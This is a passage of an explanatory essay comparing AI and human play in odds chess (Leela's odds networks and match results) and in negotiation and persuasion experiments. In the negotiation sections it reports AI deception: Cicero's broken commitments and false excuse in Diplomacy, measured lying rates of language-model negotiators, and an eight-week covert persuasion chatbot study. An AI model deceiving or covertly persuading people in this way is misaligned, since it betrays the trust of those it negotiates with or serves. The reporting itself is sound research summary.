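In a 1977 game, the Soviet program Kaissa was in check and had two main replies. It could move its king, which allowed a forced checkmate starting with a queen sacrifice, or block the check with a rook that White could take. Kaissa gave up the rook, which is the better move against a perfect opponent because it delays the mate. In Kaufman's forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), the chess programmer Uri Blass reported that the modern engine KomodoDragon makes the same choice.

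In the same thread, Brunetti (2024) asked why the king move was better if Black was lost either way. Kaufman replied that White would certainly take the rook, after which Black might as well resign, but even a grandmaster could miss the mate without a hint that it was there. He said he would rather have a 1% chance of saving the game than a 0.001% chance.

An engine like Stockfish values a move by what happens after the opponent's best reply. Against a fallible opponent, a program should average over all the replies, weighting each by how likely this opponent is to play it:

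value of a move = sum over replies of (probability of the reply × value of the position after it)

Suppose a losing program can set a trap that its opponent has a 20% chance of falling into. The program draws if the trap works and loses if it doesn't. A quieter move leads to a draw 5% of the time. Both moves lose against a perfect opponent, but against this one the trap draws four times as often. If the opponent would fall for the trap only 2% of the time, the quiet move would be better. The program therefore needs a realistic model of its opponent to choose between them.

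### How the Leela odds programs choose moves

The first version used a setting called contempt, announced in Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023). The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that the user enters how much weaker the opponent is, say 400 rating points, and Leela sharpens its play to suit that gap. Contempt worked well when Leela started without a knight, but Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse quickly as the handicap grew. Without its bishops, the network failed to account for weak squares among its pawns, as if the bishops were still there to guard them.

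In 2024, the volunteers began training new networks on odds games. They had Leela play a piece down against networks that imitate people, including one called Maia. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained Maia on Lichess games to predict the move a person would play (*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*). Maia was right up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

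According to Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a new odds network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 of these games. The handicapped side always had the same color, so the network learned strong play for one color and human play for the other. Its evaluation of a position therefore estimates the chance of winning from there against a person. Maia and similar networks seem to be good stand-ins for people. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, saw little difference between giving odds to a human rated 2500 and giving them to a human-like program of equal strength in ordinary chess.

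The new networks still played worse if they searched for too long. Leela looks ahead by adding positions one at a time to a tree of possible continuations, and it tends to follow the moves that look best so far for the side to move. The simulated opponent therefore plays better as the tree grows. Early in the search, the opponent may overlook a trap, as a person might, but a longer search finds the right reply and Leela abandons the trap. The developers had to limit the search to about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

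Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by freezing the imagined opponent. When the search reaches a position where the opponent is to move, it works as usual for a set number of visits and counts how often it tries each reply. After that, it picks replies at random in the same proportions. If a natural but losing reply received seven of the first ten visits, it keeps receiving about 70% of them, however bad it turns out to be. More search then improves Leela's own moves while the opponent stays as fallible as before. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

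| Positions searched per move | Leela's win rate, ordinary search | Leela's win rate, frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat the win rates as expected scores, the best result with a frozen opponent is about 366 rating points above the best result with ordinary search. Against people on Lichess, the gain was about 150 points. But freezing causes some blunders, because a real opponent may find the reply that the frozen one keeps missing. Later versions therefore spend part of each search on ordinary analysis, as one of the developers explained in Kaufman's thread.

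The programs also avoid even trades, because these help the side with more material, which is why titotal looked for them. Kaufman thinks this is the right strategy against any opponent, including other engines. Leela makes some exceptions. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024) describes games in which Leela exchanged its opponent's most active pieces and then used its pawns to shut in the rest. It would also sacrifice a pawn or two, on top of the missing knight, to keep the game complicated.

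People seem to find complicated positions hard to sustain. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 between top engines, all without handicaps. They measured tension by how densely the pieces attacked, defended and controlled one another's squares. Tension peaked higher in the human games, but the grandmasters then quickly simplified the position. The engines kept the tension up for much longer. Among humans, total tension over a game rose with rating and with thinking time. Leela keeps pieces on the board, so its opponents have to play the kind of position that people usually try to simplify.

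### Results against strong players

The table lists the main matches in order. A time control of 3+2 means the human had three minutes for the whole game, plus two seconds for each move. Leela usually took a second or two per move, even in the slowest games.

| Date | Opponent | Missing from Leela's side | Time control | Score, Leela to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 3–7 |
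| Fall 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | from 10+5 down to 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | queen | bullet | drawn |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
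| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | queen | 3+0 | 3–1 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen (Xiong gave up a knight) | 3+1 | 14–20 |

Navara, a Czech grandmaster, faced the first version, which used contempt with an ordinary network. He prepared by playing through more than 250 of its games by hand. Sadler reports that he settled on five rules: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple, avoid creating weaknesses and watch the clock. He won the first two games so easily that he cut his time from 5+3 to 3+2, and later to 3+1 for a while. Both of his losses came after he had cut his time.

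The specially trained networks did much better. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that one of them beat Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. No engine had beaten a grandmaster in an official match at knight odds with that much time. The best earlier record was Komodo's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

Liang's rating was almost the same as Navara's, so their results show roughly how much Leela improved in nine months. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that, at 3+2, Navara scored 75% in six games and Liang 20% in ten. That is a difference of about 430 rating points. The margin of error is wide with so few games, but Leela clearly improved. In January 2025, Caruana, then second in the world, drew only one of nine games at the same handicap and speed and lost the rest.

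Benjamin, rated 2473, had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, and he won the first two games against Leela. According to Kaufman, quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), the team raised Leela's search limit after the first day from 20,000 to 30,000 positions, which took it about a second and a half per move. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four, the last of them from a lost endgame. Kaufman acknowledged that the improvement could be a coincidence.

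Nakamura drew his bullet match at queen odds but did much worse at the smaller handicaps, where the games were slower. At rook odds he won two games, drew five and lost seven, even though he moved first in eight of the 14. Kaufman writes that Nakamura had expected the rook to matter more than it did. The team had moved the program to a faster graphics card since the knight match, but Kaufman thought this had helped only modestly.

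On November 29, 2025, players from the local chess club in Jerusalem, rated from about 1900 to 2463, played 31 classical games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman says most of its wins came from complications that a master can usually work out with enough time, but Leela kept the board so chaotic that the humans eventually overlooked something.

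Kaufman also checked the players' accuracy on Lichess, a percentage that falls when a move worsens a player's chances according to Stockfish. Nobody won with less than 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. He concluded that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfect play. But the figures partly reflect how Lichess calculates accuracy. A player who starts with a winning position and keeps it gets a high score almost by definition, and small inaccuracies lower the score only slightly when the position is still easily winning.

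Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in early 2026 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played with three minutes and no added time, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters still scored far below even. Among the other players, Felix Xie did best, with 25 points to Leela's 32.

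Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, had a losing record on his first day but finished with 20 points to 14. If he and the program were equally strong and no games were drawn, he would score at least that well about one time in five, so he may have been only about even with it. On March 21, 2026, Kaufman opened a second challenge, with two knights missing and no added time.

Drawing against Leela was much easier than beating it, because it generally accepts a repetition of moves while far behind. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a Lichess rating of about 2030, reported in Brunetti's thread that he had drawn nine games and lost one against the queen-for-knight program in 2024. In a game he posted, he locked the pawns together and then moved his pieces back and forth. His score of 45% was better than nearly all the masters managed against the 2026 version, though they, unlike him, were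 playing to win. Leela's ability to overcome a handicap therefore depends partly on whether its opponent is satisfied with a draw.

### Thinking time

At the same handicap, the result depends heavily on how long the human has to think. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimates that the first knight-odds program, in 2024, performed at about 2630 on the FIDE scale in rapid games and about 2700 in blitz. In 180 bullet games against strong players, it won 178 and drew two. Liang lost six games and won none at 3+2, but won one and drew three of his four games with more time.

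At rook odds, the gap between blitz and classical games is about 600 rating points. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500, so Kaufman thinks time matters more in odds games. His blitz figure comes from 59 games that Leela played against grandmasters from the world's top 50, winning 39, drawing 11 and losing 9.

One likely reason is that Leela seldom makes a mistake that lets its opponent recover. When two people play, they often trade mistakes, but a person who lets a winning position slip against Leela will rarely get a second chance. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the queen-for-knight program. Someone with a 2% chance of a decisive mistake on each move will get through 70 moves without one 24% of the time. Enough extra time to halve that chance would raise the figure to 49%. Over a game of that length, adding one second per move gives a player who starts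 with three minutes more than four in total.

These comparisons give the extra time only to the human. Joshi's results suggest that Leela would gain less from it. Increasing Leela's search from 800 to 20,000 positions per move against an unchanged opponent added about 205 rating points, or 44 per doubling, while the humans gained roughly 125 per doubling at rook odds. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different handicaps and opponents. But if it is roughly right, slow games favor the human even when both sides get the same extra time.

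### Biases in the online games

Most of the million games were casual, and players chose when to start and stop. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the blogger Gillen plotted the results of the Leela program that starts with two or more pieces missing, by handicap, game speed and the human's rating. Gillen won against Leela somewhat more often than the graphs predicted, and suspected that the data overstate Leela's strength.

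Gillen suggested that people who start winning consistently stop playing or choose a smaller head start, while those who keep losing stay interested. Stopping after a win distorts the results only because players with the same rating aren't equally good at odds chess. Suppose two players have the same rating, but one beats Leela 80% of the time and the other 20%, and each stops after their first win. On average the first plays 1.25 games and the second plays five, so together they win two games out of 6.25, or 32%, even though their average chance of winning is 50%. One person with a rating in the 1400s played more than a thousand games with the same head start, enough to produce a visible spike in the graph.

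Leela may also affect how people play by answering almost at once. Gillen thinks people copy its speed and move faster than they would against another human. Ehlvest, a former world number five, gave a similar explanation for losing to the queen-odds program. According to Kaufman's account in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025), none of the four games ended because a player ran out of time, but Ehlvest played his three-minute games as though he had only two minutes.

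A commenter on Gillen's article added that the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch, so people may resign sooner than they normally would. Gillen guessed that these effects together inflate Leela's apparent rating by a couple of hundred points. Another commenter, with a Lichess blitz rating of around 2470, lost his first few games at queen odds and took about 70 games to reach the point where he was winning more than half. Most people play far fewer games than that, so the online averages largely reflect play by people who are still learning to use the extra material.

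The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems. The players competed for prize money, most used real boards, and the organizers could rule out cheating. Its main bias probably runs the other way, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. If these players were underrated, Leela's performance was better than the 2321 that Kaufman calculated.

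### Forecasts made before the games

Kaufman expected a close match between Leela and Liang, who was to start with ten minutes a game. Liang narrowly won the slower games, but Leela won easily once they switched to blitz. Before Leela's match against Joel Benjamin, an international master gave it "very slim chances" of winning even one game, based on how an earlier version had played, but it won the fifth. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, had expected Leela to win at rapid speed but made no prediction for classical games, and the match was nearly even.

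The international master's mistake was easy to make. He judged the program by earlier games, and it had since improved by hundreds of rating points, while the human ratings he could look up had hardly changed. Past results are usually the best evidence about a player, but they go out of date quickly when the player is a program under development.

Forecasts about rook odds also did badly. For decades, it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any engine in a classical game. In December 2024, Blass wrote in Brunetti's thread that he found it hard to believe that FIDE Masters and International Masters could not beat the rook-odds program at 15+10. A year later he organized and helped pay for the Jerusalem event, where players had far more time. The titled players won 3 games, drew 5 and lost 9. In classical games, an extra rook is now about enough for an International Master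 and too little for most other masters.

Leela has already won most of its very fast games at queen odds against strong players, although people were even more confident about this handicap. One participant in an online debate about AI risk guessed that humans would still reliably win at queen odds even if someone spent trillions of dollars training an engine for it. In the winter of 2024–25, the queen-odds program played 446 one-minute games as White against people with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. By Kaufman's count in Blass's thread, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. Kaufman thought a match with Carlsen at this speed might be fair. Blass doubted that the best player at normal chess would also be the best at this, since moving the mouse quickly matters so much in bullet.

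The forecast about the queen still holds for strong players when they have more time. Kaufman, a grandmaster aged 78, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that he generally loses to the queen-odds program at blitz and generally wins at rapid. The team's rule of thumb from 2024 was that each extra point of material is worth about 70 rating points, and that a queen is worth 4.4 points of material more than a rook. The break-even rating at rook odds in classical games is about 2400, so if the rule also applies to those games, the break-even rating at queen odds would be around 2100. Nobody has played enough slow games at queen odds to check this.

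Knight odds should also be enough for the very best players to come out ahead in classical games. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2600 would break even, so Carlsen, whose rating had fallen to 2804 by December 2026, would have an expected score of about 0.76. No player of his strength has tried classical games at these odds.

Some handicaps are still too large for Leela against almost anyone. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights, leaving it a queen and two rooks. The reader kept trading pieces until Leela was down to something like a single rook. It then had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger.

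The break-even ratings will probably keep rising. Kaufman expects the odds programs to improve much faster than engines can at ordinary chess, where they are already strong. Gillen pointed out that the team has not tailored a program to a particular opponent. The networks learned from games against an average of many human players, but a program could study one person's past games and learn which mistakes that person tends to make.

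## Negotiation and persuasion, where both sides can gain or walk away

When two people negotiate over a car, both can come out ahead and either can walk away, unlike in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A forecast that the stronger negotiator will "win" could mean that it will get the larger share of the gains from a deal, or that it will leave the other side worse off than if they had never talked. The second is much harder to do to someone who can refuse.

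### Outside options and the bargaining range

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on business-school exercises, calls this by its textbook name, BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to their outside options. *PieArena* calls the two sides' combined gain over their outside options the pie, and measures a negotiator's success by the share that negotiator gets.

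Suppose a dealer has offered Maria $6,000 for her car, and Tom could buy an identical one elsewhere for $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, with a combined gain of $2,000. At $7,000, each gains $1,000. If Tom is a brilliant negotiator, he might get the price down to $6,200 and gain $1,800, but Maria would still gain $200. At $5,900 she would do better to sell to the dealer, so Tom's skill shouldn't get him that price. If the dealer had offered $8,500, even the best negotiator couldn't find a price that suits both.

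Maria might even do better against a stronger negotiator. If the deal also covers the delivery date and a set of winter tires, Tom may find terms that raise the pie to $3,000. Even a 40% share would then give Maria $1,200, more than half of the original pie.

The $6,000 floor protects Maria only if she knows what her outside option is worth. Suppose Tom convinces her that the dealer backs out half the time and she would have to sell for $4,000 when that happens. She will value her outside option at $5,000 and may accept $5,500, which is less than she could have had. Tom could also make the outside option itself worse, for example by pointing the dealer to a cheaper car.

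### What sets the price

Bargaining theory predicts a price from the parties' positions, without reference to skill. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as that no other deal would be better for both parties, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Under that rule, the parties choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over their outside options. For a price *p*, that product is (*p* − 6,000) × (8,000 − *p*), which is largest at $7,000. If Maria finds a second dealer who will pay $6,600, the predicted price rises to $7,300.

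The economist Ariel Rubinstein added the cost of delay in 1982. In his model the parties take turns making offers, and the pie loses value to each of them whenever one refuses. Each offer is just good enough that the other side prefers accepting it to waiting. If the first proposer keeps a fraction *d*₁ of the value after each round of delay and the other party keeps *d*₂, then

first proposer's share = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂)

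If Tom proposes first and both lose 10% per round, he gets 52.6% of the pie and the price is $6,947. If Maria loses only 5% per round, Tom's share falls to 34.5% and the price rises to $7,310.

Both theories assume that the parties know each other's positions and calculate correctly, so a clever negotiator gets no more than a dull one in the same position. Skill matters when those assumptions fail. Maria usually doesn't know what Tom could pay elsewhere, so she can gain by finding out and by hiding how little the dealer offered. A high opening price or a good reason for it may change what Tom considers fair. People also make mistakes, especially when weighing several terms at once.

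### Language models negotiating with each other

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how much of this applies to language models. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the likely demand for a product and the seller didn't, and they bargained over quantity and payment. Each round of delay reduced the value of a deal.

Excluding losses from delay, the top models captured 98.9% of the possible gain and the weakest captured 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, which never happened with the top models. The option to walk away therefore reliably protected only the models that could do the arithmetic.

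Capability was less useful for predicting who got the larger share. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Across companies, ranking models by capability sometimes failed to predict their shares. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the other companies' top models, while Google's top model kept 48%. Liang and Xu found such differences between companies even when the models could exchange only numbers, so the differences don't come only from how chatty or polite the models are.

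Patience mattered far more than capability, the buyer's type or which side proposed first. Each model's instructions specified how much it would lose by waiting, and this accounted for 90% of the variation in shares caused by the factors the experiment varied. The other three factors accounted for the remaining 10%. The exact figure depends on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor, but the direction matches Rubinstein's model.

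A strong bargaining position helps only if the negotiator uses it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested models in strong and weak positions by varying their outside options and deadlines. Most models took little account of their position. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extreme prices, and models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. A person with a good outside option could have done well against these models by holding out.

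A model's role in a negotiation can affect the outcome as much as which model it is. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) paired various models with GPT-3.5, which was already old and weak. Changing the buyer's model changed the average price reduction by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9. A single rating for each model would not reflect this difference unless it were adjusted for which model was buying.

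Lying seems to bring only a modest advantage. Zhu and colleagues used other language models to judge how often each negotiator lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several terms and 50% in negotiations over price alone, probably because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. Across models, a typical difference in lying was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in the share of the total value. Pressing hard also has a limited benefit when the other side can walk away. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports a large competition between AI agents in which dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made, but warm agents reached deals more often.

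### People against models

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was the first well-known AI to succeed against people in a game that includes negotiation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They bargain in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. Cicero beat most of its human opponents. *AI Deception* (2023) describes games in which it made commitments it never intended to keep. It also gave another player a false explanation for a ten-minute outage, saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

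*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was still poor at deceiving and persuading people. The study covered about two dozen games, with more than 200 hours of human play, and separated what the players said from what they did on the board. Cicero's wins are therefore weak evidence about how it would do in a negotiation that depends on talk alone.

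More recent models negotiate well without that help. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, business students who had just taken a negotiation course bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5. In one exercise, the students sold a property and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 got an average of 60.3% of the pie in the 68 sessions analyzed. With that share, Tom would pay about $6,800 for Maria's car, compared with $7,000 if they split the pie evenly. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so its role may explain part of its lead.

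The other exercise was a job negotiation over several terms. Zhu and colleagues assigned the roles at random and coached the students on this kind of deal beforehand. The students got 53.8% of the pie in 40 sessions, a lead that could be due to chance. In a similar exercise, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached deals worth 96% of the largest possible pie, while pairs of students reached deals worth 87%. GPT-5's clearest advantage in such negotiations may therefore be in finding deals worth more in total, which benefits the other side too.

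Models and people can also reach similar totals in very different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. Programs that calculated the most profitable trade refused many offers.

People can find exploits in negotiation too. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The shop could have refused to sell and kept its goods. A simple program that rejected any sale below cost would have protected it, whatever the journalists wrote. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models, and a person facing a stronger negotiator can do much the same by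 setting a minimum price before the talks begin.

### People represented by unequal models

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let AI models trade its employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. Each of 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and a Claude agent then bargained for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone in two of them, including the one whose deals the employees carried out. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

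On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was around an eighth of that price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its results.

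The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Anthropic also asked employees to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is weak evidence either way, because coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. People may have missed the difference because it was only a few dollars. A larger loss, or one that repeated with every purchase, might be easier to notice.

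Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), studied a market for secondhand books. The researchers reran each trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The agents' main problem was that they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better haggling can't fully make up for this, because an agent that doesn't know what its person wants can't tell a good deal from a bad one.

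### Trials of persuasion

A listener can disagree, leave or never start the conversation, although persuasion has no price range to bargain over. Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. They compare the change with that of a control group who chatted about something neutral.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of people on ten British policy questions. They randomly assigned each listener to a human or an AI, without saying which, for a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

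| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, with help from the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

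The AI systems shifted listeners' views by about 13 points. Among listeners who began on the other side, 48% ended up agreeing with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI systems never debated the humans directly, so these figures are not win rates.

No individual persuader clearly matched the AI either. Debaters had only about 18 conversations each before the coaching, too few to measure one person well. The main analysis also pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an unusually good persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues repeated it without that adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates then looked significantly better than the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

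As in odds chess, the AI's lead came largely from its speed under time limits. It wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters, who were the most persuasive people in the experiment. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

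In a further trial, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act may take different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people facts was among the best approaches for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures. However, the eight approaches differed little in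 how many signatures they got, so a weak link between the two effects would have been hard to detect.

Shoppers may be easier to influence than voters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose among books, a fifth of which were sponsored. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% in the least effective condition, which is about what random choice would produce. People choosing a book have little at stake and may have no strong preference to overcome.

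### How long the effects last, and who listens

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI was still 1.5 points ahead. The effect on donations had disappeared after four or five months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier and larger set of experiments, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

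All of these listeners had agreed to talk, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it for at least four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

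The single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would be shifts of about 21 percentage points and one percentage point, respectively. During the eight weeks, the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after Velez and colleagues added prompts that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned it.

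Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. If we assume the hidden persuasion affected only the 60% who encountered it, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is presumably less persuasive than a full argument. The comparison also favors the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while much of the effect of earlier hidden remarks may have faded.

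These results suggest that reaching people is a bigger obstacle than persuading them once they listen. An AI twice as good at arguing gains little if nobody raises the subject. But the chatbot in this trial had to stay inconspicuous and could mention basic income at most once per conversation. An AI that could choose its listeners, contact them repeatedly and argue openly would have more ways to influence them, though they could still stop replying.

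### Does general capability predict the results?

A rating system can describe negotiation results once they are known. Zhu and colleagues gave each model a skill number and fitted a curve with the same shape as Elo's, but used it to predict a share of the pie instead of an expected score in a game. They also corrected for each model's role and who spoke first. GPT-5's share in the property exercise was 0.603, which corresponds to a rating gap of only 73 points on the Elo curve. A much better negotiator can still have a small lead on this scale, because an informed opponent won't accept just any split.

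Such results are harder to predict from a model's general capability before it negotiates or persuades anyone. The best evidence for a steady relation comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Persuasion rose by about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and by 1.8 points among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. By comparison, a tenfold increase in Jones's Hex experiments multiplied the best networks' odds of winning by about 18.

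Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the relation between size and persuasiveness nearly vanished. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1). In a direct comparison, it beat an earlier version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points. Based on the fitted trend, a similar gain from size alone would take more than a hundred times as much computing power. The researchers also raised a small model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older and far larger GPT-4o, by having a second model choose its most persuasive replies.

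*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reported that gains in persuasiveness were leveling off, with the best models of the time barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better only because they completed the task more reliably, and the best ones already completed it perfectly. This conflicts with later results less than it seems to, because if every tenfold increase in scale adds the same number of points, each additional computer adds less than the one before. But the later results do count against the idea that persuasion had stopped improving, since changes in training still produced large gains.

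Negotiation results are similarly mixed. *The Automated but Risky Game* found that larger models bargained better, and Opus beat Haiku in Anthropic's market. Both results fit a steady relation between capability and bargaining success, as does the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Yet Qwen did badly as a seller despite its general ability, and the best models in Liang and Xu's experiment had only about 1% of the possible gain left to capture. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, extra software for planning and tracking the other side's interests helped weak models a lot but the strongest ones little. Knowing which model is more capable therefore helps predict which will do better, particularly if the same company trained both, but is much less useful for predicting by how much.

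If the AI's persuasive lead comes from making more claims, that lead may become harder to extend. In the 2026 trials, going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points, and the relation was roughly logarithmic. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims in a single conversation, more than most people would read in a quarter of an hour. A stronger AI would probably have to choose better arguments instead of adding more, and it is hard to tell from these trials how much it could gain that way.

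## What trial matches between AI and people can show

A trial match is a real contest between an AI and people, held or used to learn which is stronger. Its result has a margin of error that depends mostly on the number of games. The persuasion experiments drew on tens of thousands of listeners, while the best-known contests between AI systems and human champions lasted five or six games, yet people have drawn much larger conclusions from those contests.

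### How many games it takes

Suppose an AI plays 30 games against people and loses none. If its chance of losing each game were 10%, it would go unbeaten only 4% of the time, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. If the chance were 5%, it would go unbeaten 21% of the time. The 30 games are therefore fairly good evidence against a loss rate of 10% or more, but poor evidence against one of 5%.

After *n* games without a loss, the highest loss rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence is the solution of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For long matches, this is close to the 3/*n* limit that applied to titotal's games against Stockfish.

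| Games without a loss | Highest plausible loss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

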